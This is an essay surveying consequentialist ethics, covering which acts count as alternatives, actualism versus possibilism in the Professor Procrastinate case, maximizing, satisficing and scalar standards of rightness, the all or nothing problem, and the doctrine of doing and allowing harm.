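Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has criticised Norcross on this point and thinks we need guidelines for telling which alternative is appropriate. Suppose a rescuer saves seven of the ten people in the fire. Two onlookers agree about how good every possible rescue would have been, but one calls the rescue good and the other calls it bad because the rescuer could have saved all ten. Norcross compares them to two people who disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different ideas of how tall professionals usually are. He sees no need to settle which of them is right. A remark may be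 true in the sense the speaker meant, even if the listener takes it in a sense that makes it false.

Sinnott-Armstrong prefers contrastivism, the view that basic moral judgments always compare an act with stated alternatives. On this view, rescuing seven people was good *rather than* rescuing six, and bad *rather than* rescuing ten. Both onlookers can accept both judgments. Norcross thinks the two views are very close, because both treat comparisons as basic.

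In practice, contrastivists have the better advice. Saying that mending the roof was better than staying in bed but worse than opening the food bank is more informative than calling it good, and leaves less to argue about. But if Priya asks on Saturday morning whether she should mend the roof, a list of comparisons does not tell her. She can get an answer by comparing mending the roof with everything else she could do, but only if she knows what counts as an option.

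### Which acts are alternatives

In 1968, Hector-Neri Castañeda showed that a badly drawn list can lead a utilitarian into contradiction. The puzzle appeared in *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains it with an example of Fred Westphal's. On a warm day, the best thing a teacher called Tom can do for his class is to open the window, for fresh air, and shut the door, to keep out noise. The contradiction follows in four steps:

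1. Tom ought to open the window and shut the door, because doing both has the best results.
2. If someone ought to do two things together, they ought to do each of them. In symbols, O(A and B) implies O(A) and O(B). So Tom ought to open the window, and he ought to shut the door.
3. According to the utilitarian principle, Tom ought to do something only if it has better results than any alternative.
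4. Opening the window must therefore have better results than shutting the door, and shutting the door must have better results than opening the window.

Castañeda thought utilitarians should give up the "only if" in the third step. Lars Bergström's answer has had more influence. He pointed out that two acts are alternatives only if the agent cannot do both. Tom can open the window *and* shut the door, so these acts are not alternatives. Tom has four alternatives: doing both, only opening the window, only shutting the door, and doing neither.

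In *Binary act consequentialism*, Gustafsson (2024) supports Bergström's condition by arguing that act-consequentialism is supposed to guide choices, and nobody has to choose between two acts they can do together. The list of alternatives must also cover everything the agent can do, since otherwise it might leave out the best outcome.

Even a list that meets both conditions can mislead. In an example of Gustafsson's, you can stay where you are (worth 2), walk and talk (worth 3), or walk in silence (worth 1). Suppose that if you walked, you would do so in silence. If the list contains only "walk" and "don't walk", you ought to stay, because walking would lead to an outcome worth 1. If it contains all three options, staying is wrong, because walking and talking is better. The two lists divide up the same situation differently, and the shorter one misleads because "walk" covers both a good way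 of walking and a bad one, and you would choose the bad one.

### Professor Procrastinate

The same difficulty arises when the good and bad ways of doing something lie in the future. The best-known case comes from the philosopher Holly Smith. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that he will soon present at a job interview. If she agrees and writes the comments, he will get an excellent job. If she declines, he will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and a worse job. If she agrees but writes nothing, he will get no job at all. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would keep putting them off and never write them.

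Actualists think Procrastinate ought to decline, because we should judge an act by what the agent would do afterwards. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because we should judge it by the best the agent could do afterwards. For any act x, let W(x) be the value of what *would* happen if the agent did x, and let M(x) be the value of the best that *could* happen:

| Act | W: what would happen | M: the best that could happen |
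|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, state actualism as the rule that a person ought to do something exactly when what would happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did not, or O(x) if and only if W(x) > W(¬x). This rule combines claim C with the strong form of claim B, and it defines V(¬x) as the value of what would happen if the agent did not do x. Possibilists hold that an act is obligatory exactly when it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform. For Procrastinate, this means replacing W with M.

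The two sides agree about what Procrastinate can do but disagree about whether her avoidable future failure should count when we decide what she ought to do today.

#### Objections to possibilism

Possibilists sometimes tell people to do things that would lead to disaster. Timmerman and Cohen imagine an evil Professor Smith, who receives the same request. She could agree and write helpful comments. But if she agreed, she would in fact plagiarise the paper and murder the student to avoid being caught. If she declined, she would plagiarise the paper and persuade the student to give up philosophy. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is the first step in the best thing she can do.

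Possibilists usually reply by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Smith has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write them. This makes possibilism much less dangerous, but Smith then keeps the student alive by following the conditional duty, and actualists can fairly ask why that duty should be secondary.

A friend who knows Procrastinate well would tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman answered that good advice can be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This explains what the friend should say, but it is less helpful when Procrastinate, knowing her own habits, asks herself what to do, since she can hardly benefit from deceiving herself.

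Christopher Woodard compares these cases with ordinary prudence. A woman who is afraid of flying would be best off if she bought a plane ticket and used it. But she knows she would not board the plane, so buying the ticket seems foolish. Possibilists must either say that she ought to buy it or explain why prudence differs from morality. Michael Zimmerman says she ought to buy it. He thinks that prudence and morality both depend on what she can control, and she can control whether she boards.

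#### Objections to actualism

Actualists face the opposite complaint, that they excuse people too easily. On their view, Procrastinate has no duty to agree, and the only reason is that she is unreliable. They also hold that Evil Professor Smith ought to decline, even though declining leads to plagiarism and the end of the student's career, and even though she could easily have behaved well.

Someone might exploit this. In another of Timmerman and Cohen's cases, Gabi has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she can use it to save three lives, but she knows that she would buy a games console instead. So she buys the console today to avoid facing the choice tomorrow and doing wrong. If she cannot control today what she would do tomorrow, many actualists have to say that she has done nothing wrong.

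Actualists can reply that it would be worse to ignore how people will behave. Agreeing is the first step in both the best and the worst things Procrastinate can do, and she would go on to do the worst. Possibilists can also let people off too easily, as the case of Apathetic Andy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists permit him to play games because he *could* still give tomorrow, but if he plays, the charity gets nothing.

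A more technical objection is that actualism creates incompatible duties. Procrastinate ought to decline, because 5 is better than 0, but she also ought to agree and write the comments, because 10 is better than anything that would happen otherwise.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, replied that Procrastinate has a duty to decline only because she would not write the comments if she agreed. If she did agree and write them, she would have had no duty to decline, so she can do everything she ought to do.

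This works only if there is a definite fact about what she would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, considers cases where failure is very likely but not certain. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that Procrastinate would write the comments. The expected value of agreeing is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and she ought to decline. If she agrees and does write them, the outcome is good, but she still failed in her duty to decline because she was very unlikely to write them.

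The post suggests that actualists should give up the duty to perform a whole series of acts. It would be desirable for Procrastinate to agree and then write the comments, but for now she can only agree or decline. This seems the best solution, and it gives a sensible rule. If p is the chance that she will write the comments, agreeing is better in expectation when 10p > 5, so she should agree only if she is more likely than not to write them.

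Timmerman and Cohen think possibilists and actualists are each right about a different sense of "ought". In the possibilist sense, Smith ought to agree and write the comments, and we can criticise her for not doing so. In the actualist sense, she ought to decline, and this sense should guide her because it takes account of how badly she will behave. The proposal explains why both verdicts are tempting, though some will find it too convenient to add a second kind of "ought" whenever the first gives the wrong answer.

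#### What the agent can settle now

Both sides can make some progress by asking how much of the future the agent controls when choosing. *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman, 2016) describes a sadistic doctor called Suzy, who can cure her patient completely with two shots of one drug or add fewer years to his life with two shots of another. If she gave the first shot of the complete cure, she would withhold the second, and he would die. If she started the weaker drug, she would give both shots. Actualists conclude that she ought to start the weaker drug.

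But suppose Suzy has as much control over the second shot as over the first. Actualists don't excuse her from giving the first shot just because she isn't going to give it, and Cohen and Timmerman see no good reason to excuse her from the complete cure just because she wouldn't give the second. They propose that we take an agent's later conduct as fixed only if the agent cannot settle it now by forming the right intentions. If Suzy can settle both shots now, she ought to give the complete cure. Otherwise, the weaker drug is the best she can be sure of giving.

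This fits Pettit's account, on which an option must be up to the agent. If Procrastinate can decide today to write the comments and know that she will, "agree and write" is one of her options, and she should take it. If nothing she decides today will lead her to write them next month, her only options today are agreeing and declining.

Control is not enough to fix the simple actualist rule, because the rule compares an act only with its omission. Cohen and Timmerman show this with Dexter, who is in a room with three innocent people, Vince, Joey and Maria. He can kill any of them or none of them. But he is in a killing mood and would kill both Joey and Maria if he did not kill Vince. Killing only Vince would lead to one death and not doing so would lead to two, so under the rule he should kill Vince. We avoid this absurd result if we compare killing Vince with everything else Dexter can do,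 including killing nobody.

Gustafsson still defends comparing an act only with its omission, as he thinks Bentham did. He considers Bergström's version of Hamlet's choice, in which it would be best for Hamlet to live and marry Ophelia, second best to die, and worst to live without marrying her. If Hamlet lived, he wouldn't marry her. When each act is compared only with its omission, Hamlet ought to die and also ought to marry Ophelia, though he can't do both. Gustafsson answers much as Jackson and Pargetter did. If Hamlet lived and married Ophelia, living would be better than dying, and he would have no duty to die. Similarly, if Dexter killed nobody, he would have no duty to kill Vince.

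This may save the theory from contradiction, but the theory still implies that Dexter, as he actually is, ought to kill Vince, which few people will believe. The theory also doesn't make his decision any simpler. Gustafsson says that Hamlet can find the course that avoids all wrongdoing if he knows the outcome of every combination of acts open to him, but to know that, he must already have listed all his options.

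### How to state the comparison

Anyone who wants to know whether an act is better than not doing it can avoid most of these confusions by taking the following steps:

1. **Say who is choosing, and when.** Procrastinate's options today differ from those she will have next month, when the comments are due.
2. **List the options.** They should exclude one another and together cover everything the agent can do, including nothing. If there are better and worse ways of taking an option, and the agent can settle now which it will be, list them separately. "Walk" is too vague if you can decide whether to talk.
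3. **Work out what would follow from each option.** Include what the agent and other people would do afterwards. Where this is uncertain, use probabilities, and don't assume good behaviour that the agent cannot guarantee.
4. **Choose the baseline to suit the question.** Someone deciding what to do should compare each option with the best of the others. Someone asking what difference an act made should compare it with what would otherwise have happened, or with a weighted average if nobody knows.
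5. **Name the baseline in the verdict.** If another baseline that people might reasonably have in mind would reverse the verdict, give that comparison too. Priya's mending the roof was 6 better than staying in bed and 4 worse than opening the food bank.

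## Whether being better than omission makes an act right

We need a standard of rightness to tell whether Priya acted rightly in mending the roof, and comparing her options does not give us one. The standard we choose also determines whether a right act is always better than its omission (claim B), and whether an act that is better than its omission is right, so that omitting it is wrong (claim C).

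### Doing the best one can

The maximizing standard is the classic utilitarian standard, allowing for ties. An act is right only if no other option has a better outcome, and obligatory only if every other option has a worse outcome.

As with Moore's definition of duty, B is therefore true of obligatory acts, whichever alternative we choose as the baseline. But B is not true of every permissible act. Suppose two equally good ropes lie on the quay and the woman throws the left one. If she had not, she would have thrown the other, and the man would have been just as safe. So throwing the left rope was right, but no better than not throwing it.

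C fails as soon as there is a third option. Mending the roof was better than staying in bed, but a maximizer has to say that Priya acted wrongly, because opening the food bank was better still. With only two options C holds, since an act that is better than its omission is then the best one available. Some of C's appeal may come from imagining choices with only two options. Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, mentions the choice between helping an old woman across the road and mugging her. It is easy to call one of those acts right and the other wrong, but much harder when the choice is between helping her and giving blood.

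When every option is bad, the right act may be one that nobody would call good. Suppose a mayor is short of money. She can close the small library (worth −3), close the large one (worth −8), or do nothing and let the town go bankrupt, which will close both (worth −11). A maximizer thinks she must close the small library. Closing it is better than not closing it, as B requires, but it still harms the people who use that library.

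### Acts beyond duty

Norcross borrows a harder case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A doctor hears of an epidemic in a remote village. He could go and help, at great risk to his life, or stay home. Going would do more good, but most people think he may stay. Philosophers call an act like going *supererogatory*, meaning that it is better than some other permissible option but goes beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the idea with a two-tier picture of morality, in which everyone must meet certain duties but nobody can expect everyone to live up to the higher ideals.

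Maximizers cannot accept the upper tier, because on their view the doctor does wrong by staying if going is best. *Consequentialism and its critics* describes the common-sense objection that act-consequentialism is too demanding for this reason, and also too permissive, because it allows people to break rules against harming others when that has the best outcome.

The doctor's case also counts against C. Going is the better of his only two options, so if he is free to stay, C fails even in the simplest kind of choice.

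Norcross thinks maximizers can respectably answer that morality is very demanding. People once thought it was common sense that women had a lower moral status than men, and Aristotle and Hume accepted such views. These examples show that common sense can be badly wrong, though not that it is wrong about the doctor. But they give some reason for suspicion, because the old views suited the people who held them, and it suits most of us to believe that we needn't give up much for strangers.

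Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, raises a similar doubt. Perhaps the doctor does wrong by staying, but staying is still reasonable because his reasons for wanting to live outweigh his moral reasons to go. Faraci points out that people would rather think of themselves as doing right than as reasonably doing wrong, which might explain why so many believe in acts beyond duty. A maximizer who accepts this explanation can keep C for choices between two options, but has to admit that people sometimes have good reason to act wrongly.

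### Doing enough good

In the 1980s, Michael Slote suggested a less demanding form of consequentialism called satisficing. It holds that an act is right if its outcome is good enough, even if another option is better. What counts as enough can depend on the sacrifice involved. As Norcross explains, a satisficer can let the doctor stay at home but insist that he post a box of tablets to the village if that would save everyone. This is close to how people ordinarily think about charity. In an example from *Satisficing*, giving away half your income seems obviously better than giving away a twentieth, but it isn't obligatory.

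On this standard, an act is obligatory when it is the only good enough option. It is then better than all the others, so B still holds for obligatory acts. But a permissible act can now be worse than its omission, and C fails whenever the omission is good enough too.

Satisficers also have to say what "enough" means. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz distinguishes an absolute cut-off from one that depends on the other options. With an absolute cut-off, the mayor might be unable to do anything right, since all her options are bad. A relative cut-off avoids this problem because closing the small library is better than both alternatives.

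The best-known objection applies to either kind. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of the theory and argued that all of them allow people to bring about a less than ideal outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose that saving ten lives is good enough. A lifeboat is on its way to twenty people on a sinking ferry and will reach them all in time if the harbour master does nothing. He calls it back for a few minutes, for no reason, and it reaches only ten of them in time. Ten people are saved, so a simple satisficer has to call this permissible, even though it is much worse than doing nothing, which would have taken no effort.

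Bradley argued that taking the agent's sacrifice into account does not solve the problem. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, instead limits how much willpower we can be morally required to use. According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, this view also requires people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making. The harbour master therefore has to leave the lifeboat alone, since calling it back takes no less effort.

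This deals with the ferry case, but Slater remains unconvinced that satisficing can be saved. Measuring sacrifice by willpower may also require too little of people who find kindness difficult. Suppose a lazy doctor needed as much willpower to post the tablets as a brave doctor would need to go to the village. Few of us would think the lazy doctor was permitted to leave the tablets in the drawer.

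### The all or nothing problem

In 2017 Joe Horton published a puzzle that causes trouble for satisficers and for nearly everyone else who believes in acts beyond duty. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, states it this way. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both children by sacrificing your arms. The puzzle arises from three plausible claims, which together lead to a fourth:

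1. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other at no further cost.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Hardly anyone can accept the fourth claim. It implies that someone who dislikes one of the children, and is willing to give up her arms only for the other, should let both die.

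A maximizer avoids the problem by denying the first claim, since saving both children has the best outcome. Satisficers cannot avoid it so easily. Muñoz points out that saving one child is better than saving nobody, so if saving nobody is good enough, saving one must be too. A single cut-off therefore cannot allow saving nobody and saving both while forbidding saving only one.

#### Willingness to make the sacrifice

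Horton answers that the first claim depends on what you are willing to do. If you are unwilling to lose your arms for anyone, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them for one child, you can't use the loss as an excuse, and you ought to save both.

Pummer finds two difficulties with Horton's view. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so the view implies that they were required to make it and did not go beyond duty. Horton knows this and thinks we can still admire people for what they are willing to give up. Second, the view is harsher on people who are willing to help. Suppose you are willing to save the children but also love your arms, and in the end you keep your arms. A second person was never willing to help and also keeps his arms. Horton's view implies that only you have done wrong, which would be odd.

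#### Permission to do the next best thing

Pummer rejects the third claim instead. The claim works well in ordinary cases. If you may say something nice or say nothing, but may not say something nasty, then you should say nothing if you are not going to be nice. But he thinks it gives an absurd result in another case. You can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press a second button that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. If you press either button, you die in agony. Doing nothing is surely permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong, because you could save the foot as well without any further sacrifice. If the third claim were true, anyone who was not going to press the second button would have to let a hundred children die.

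According to Pummer, you ought to save both children or neither, but *if* you are not going to save both, you may save one. This permission is conditional, so it doesn't make it acceptable to save only one child when you could save both. It only means that once you have ruled out saving both, you are not morally required to bring about the worst outcome by saving neither.

#### Wrong but better

Muñoz explains how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He thinks we need two kinds of consideration. Reasons count in favour of an option. Prerogatives, such as the prerogative not to harm yourself, can make an option permissible without making it any better. An option is permissible if its reasons and prerogatives together are at least as strong as the reasons for each alternative. He illustrates this with the following weights:

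| Option | Reasons | Prerogative | Total | Strongest reasons for an alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | Permissible |
| Save one child | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Wrong |
| Save both children | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Permissible |

You have a prerogative to keep your arms, but it doesn't permit you to sacrifice them for less good than the sacrifice could achieve. Gordon-Solmon (2020) makes a similar point. The prerogative protects only your interest in keeping your arms, so if you sacrifice them, you have a duty to rescue both children.

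Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler defend the opposite view, that permissible acts are always morally better than wrong ones. As Faraci reconstructs it, their argument has two premises: that better acts have stronger moral reasons behind them, and that an act must be permissible if the moral reasons for it are at least as strong as those for some permissible alternative. Faraci replies that the second premise holds only if reasons affect permissibility in just one way. The premise is false if the risk to your life can excuse you from a rescue without making it better to stay away. He leaves open whether we should believe in acts beyond duty, and so whether we need this more complicated account of how reasons affect permissibility.

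Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, also thinks that permissible acts are always better than wrong alternatives. Otherwise, morality's instruction would sometimes be, "Don't do what it is better to do". He compares this to a child whose father tells him to clean his room and not do the dishes, while his mother says it would be better to do the dishes. Tucker's solution is that the ranking changes when a new option appears. If two children are in danger and you can save only one or neither, saving one is better. Once you can also save both, saving only one becomes wrong and worse than saving neither.

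Muñoz has a good answer to the charge of incoherence. Saving one child is wrong because it is worse than saving both, and it is better than saving nobody because a child lives. These two comparisons are consistent. Tucker's reversal also does not help consequentialists who want to keep claim C. He uses "better" to mean what morality recommends we choose, whereas C concerns outcomes. The fact that someone could have saved the second child does not make a world in which one survives worse than a world in which both die.

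Similar cases come up in ordinary life. Pummer and Horton both argue that it is often wrong to give money to a charity that does much less good than another, even if it would be permissible to give nothing. Faraci discusses Barbara, who could open a factory in a poor country and pay an unfair wage that is still far more than her workers could earn elsewhere. Many people think it would be permissible for her to stay away and wrong to pay the unfair wage, but also that paying it would be better than staying away.

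### Better and worse without right and wrong

Norcross has the same doubts about right acts as he does about good ones. On his scalar view, consequentialists should only rank acts as better or worse, and stop looking for a line between right and wrong. Because this view doesn't require any act, it avoids the objection that consequentialism is too demanding. It would be best for the doctor to go to the village, but it doesn't follow that he must go, and he isn't necessarily free of all moral fault if he stays.

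In his main argument, he supposes that people must give 10 percent of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12. For each of them the difference is $5,000, which would do the same amount of good. A utilitarian would try equally hard to persuade either man to give the higher amount, even though only Smith would be doing wrong by giving the lower one.

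A second version tests whether meeting a duty has any value in itself. Suppose the duty is to give $10,000. Smith is now deciding between giving $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. Persuading Jones would raise $1,001, and persuading Smith would raise $1,000. No utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith, even though Jones will fall short of his duty whatever he decides. If getting someone to meet the duty were worth even slightly more than a dollar, it would be better to persuade Smith.

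Norcross adds that any cut-off is arbitrary, including the maximizers'. We give medals to the first three runners in a race, but we could have honoured the first four. He thinks the line between the best option and the second best is just as arbitrary. Chappell may have an answer for satisficers, since he uses a separate theory of blameworthiness to work out how much good is enough.

Critics of the scalar view can accept everything Norcross says about the money. Someone choosing whom to persuade may have no reason to care which of the two men does his duty. But Smith wants to know whether he *must* give the extra $1,000 or whether it would merely be better if he did. A maximizer can tell him, and can still rank all the wrong options from nearly good enough to appalling. There can also be a grey area between right and wrong, just as there is between short and tall.

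Norcross replies that a theory can guide people without containing commands. Knowing that cauliflower is better for you than pizza gives you a reason to eat it, and the greater the difference, the stronger the reason. Critics compare this with a doctor who describes a patient's options but never says what to do. That is fine when a competent adult is deciding about her own treatment. But suppose the patient is an unconscious child who will almost certainly die without a safe operation, and the parents refuse it. Most people think the doctor has to operate if she can, and that it would be too weak to say only that operating is much better.

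The two sides also disagree about blame. Utilitarians normally decide whether to blame someone by asking whether it will do any good. Norcross argues that wrongness therefore can't simply mean that punishment would be useful. He imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still have good effects, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done wrong. Critics answer that blame can be *fitting* even when it is useless, and that Agnes doesn't deserve it because she has done everything morality could demand of her. If morality makes no demands, it is hard to explain what anyone deserves blame for.

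Norcross's charity cases make it very doubtful that doing one's duty adds anything to the value of an outcome. But they do not show that people can make decisions without the idea of duty. Norcross accepts that societies may be happier if they keep the words "right" and "wrong", and thinks only extensive research could settle the matter.

### Claims B and C under each standard

The table shows whether the two claims hold when "better" means having a better outcome. It includes a fourth standard, which judges acts by their outcomes but follows Muñoz in adding a prerogative to avoid great sacrifices.

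| Standard | B, if "right" means obligatory | B, if "right" means permissible | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Holds | Fails when options tie | Holds with two options, but can fail with more because a third may be better still |
| Satisficing | Holds if at least one option is good enough | Fails, because a good enough act can be worse than its omission | Fails, because the omission may be good enough too |
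| Maximizing with a prerogative to avoid great sacrifices | Holds | Fails, because you may keep your arms and save nobody | Fails, because saving both children is better than saving nobody but not obligatory |
| Scalar | Does not apply, because no act is obligatory | Does not apply, because the theory does not sort acts into permissible and wrong | Fails, because being better never makes an act obligatory |

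## Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

On every standard of rightness considered so far that makes any act obligatory, doing an obligatory act has a better outcome than omitting it. This no longer holds if rightness also depends on how a harm comes about. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, describes a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a third man, Charlie, who cannot get free. If the rescuer stops to help him, the two injured men will die. In the other version, the boulder is blocking the road, and the rescuer can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down the slope, where it will crush Charlie.

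Most people think the rescuer may drive past Charlie in the first version but must not push the boulder in the second, although the choice in both is between one death and two. If they are right, leaving the boulder alone is obligatory even though its outcome is worse, so claim B is false. Claim C is then false too, because pushing the boulder is better than not pushing it but still wrong. The rescuer has nothing to lose either way, so a prerogative to avoid great sacrifices cannot explain these judgments.

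Philosophers call the principle behind them the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. It holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm that was coming anyway. Act-consequentialists reject the doctrine. They give a death the same weight however it comes about, so they would tell the rescuer to push the boulder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes what follows if the distinction makes no moral difference. Nobody could object to a lethal injection where it would be permissible to let the patient die, or to bombing civilians where this would minimise the number of deaths in a war. Our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles should also cause an outcry. But the doctrine is puzzling too, because Charlie would have lived in either version if the rescuer had chosen differently, and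 it is not obvious why the way she contributed to his death should matter so much.

### Separating the distinction from others

Killing usually differs from letting die in several ways at once, so we can easily attribute a moral difference to that distinction when something else explains it. Intention is one of these other factors. A driver who runs someone over without noticing kills her without intending to. A man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it.

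Ease of avoidance doesn't reliably distinguish doing harm from allowing it. It is generally easier to avoid killing people than to save them, but there are exceptions. Throwing someone a life preserver takes almost no effort, while a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to stop a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. Certainty doesn't reliably distinguish them either. A poisoner kills even if the victim had a 20 percent chance of surviving the dose, while the only person who can water a plant allows it to die by leaving it dry, even though that makes its death certain.

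Bodily movement is the hardest factor to separate from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philippa Foot, whose work in the 1960s and 1970s began the modern debate, argued that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a donor lets a starving child die by telephoning her attorney to cancel a payment. If Foot and Bennett are right, a person can do harm by omission and merely allow it by acting. Philosophers disagree about how to classify some cases like these, especially when someone removes a barrier that was holding back a harm.

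Defining doing harm as the worse of the two would also be a mistake. It would settle the question without argument, as Moore's definition of duty settled claim B, and it would wrongly count parents who let their children starve as doing harm and people who kill in self-defence as allowing it.

### Two men and a drowning child

We might test whether the distinction matters in itself by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. Rachels (1975) did this in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* to challenge the rule that doctors may sometimes let patients die but must never kill them. He describes a patient with incurable throat cancer who is in terrible pain and asks the doctor to end it. If the doctor only withholds treatment, the patient may take longer to die and suffer more than he would with a lethal injection. Doctors who still refuse to give the injection seem to think that killing is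 worse in itself than letting someone die.

Rachels then imagines two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit a large sum if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith creeps into the bathroom and drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones creeps in with the same plan, but sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and watches him drown.

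Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones would have at least a partial defence because he only stood and watched, but he has no defence at all. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He suggests that killing seems worse because most killings we hear about are murders, while the cases of letting die we hear about usually involve doctors with humane motives.

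Scott Hill replied that the two cases also differ in the options each man had. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith had no chance merely to let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Rachels could instead explain the difference by the man's motive, since someone who insists on killing a boy who is already dying seems to want to kill for its own sake, which is a worse motive than greed.

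Frances Kamm imagines that we could bring the child back to life by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Anyone who agrees has found a moral difference between the two, though people already convinced by Rachels may want to treat both men alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also mentions Richard Trammell's worry that both men are so malicious that we may fail to notice a smaller difference between what they did.

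#### Why one pair of cases is not enough

Shelly Kagan, who himself rejects the doctrine, argued that no general rule follows from the case of Smith and Jones, even if Rachels is right about it. Rachels needs what Kagan calls the additive assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If killing always added the same amount of wrongness, a single matched pair in which it made no difference would show that it adds nothing. But factors may combine in other ways. For example, warmth spoils milk but not salt, so its lack of effect on salt doesn't show that temperature never affects food.

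Other pairs of cases also point the opposite way. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) describes Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards a man called Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the other, the boulder blocks Bob's route. He pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

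If the bathtub case shows that killing is never worse in itself than letting die, the boulder case shows by the same reasoning that it is. These conclusions cannot both be true, so a single pair of cases cannot establish a general rule. This limits the doctrine's defenders as much as Rachels, since they cannot prove the doctrine from Bob and Victor alone.

#### What the doctrine is about

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine as the claim that harmful action is harder to *justify* than harmful inaction. This claim does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. Quinn's analogy, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter your home without permission. But if the police break in without any justification, this is, if anything, worse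 than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

Suppose that saving two lives is enough to justify letting one person die, but that it takes saving a hundred to justify killing one. Smith and Jones each stand to gain only an inheritance, which justifies neither killing nor letting die, so they may be equally bad. The mountain rescuer can save two lives, which is enough to justify leaving Charlie in the boulder's path but not pushing the boulder at him. Quinn's reading therefore fits both the bathtub and boulder cases, and it is the best answer to Rachels. But it does not explain why killing should need so much more justification than letting die.

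### Bennett's analysis

To decide whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, we need to know how the two differ. One suggestion is that people cause the harms they do and not the harms they allow. But when houseplants die because their owner forgot to water them, most theories of causation count the owner's failure as a cause.

Another suggestion is that we do a harm, rather than allow it, if it would not have happened had we never existed. Kagan tests this with the case of a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance. The king refuses to feed him, and he starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. The suggestion therefore implies that the king does the harm, but he has clearly only let his brother die.

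Asking what would have happened if the agent had been somewhere else also fails to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The prisoner would have died even if Franz had been absent, but Franz certainly killed him. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to take over does not make Franz's act any less wrong.

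Bennett's proposal was to compare what the agent did with everything else the agent could have done at the time. It works in four steps:

1. Consider all the ways the agent could have moved.
2. Find the least informative fact about the agent's behaviour that is enough to complete an explanation of the harm. If a woman jogs past a drowning man, we could explain his death by saying that she jogged, but it is enough to say that she did not pull him out.
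3. Ask how many of the possible movements this fact rules out. If it rules out most of them, it is a positive fact. If it leaves most of them open, it is a negative fact.
4. If the fact is positive, the agent does the harm. If it is negative, the agent allows it.

Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it. Suppose the jogger could have moved in 1,000 ways, and only ten would have pulled the man out. He dies in the other 990, so she allows his death. If she had instead pushed him in, and only ten of the 1,000 movements would have done that, she would have killed him.

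Described this way, the distinction seems to have no moral significance. The 989 other ways in which the jogger could have left the man to drown do not excuse her. Bennett accepted this and concluded that doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it.

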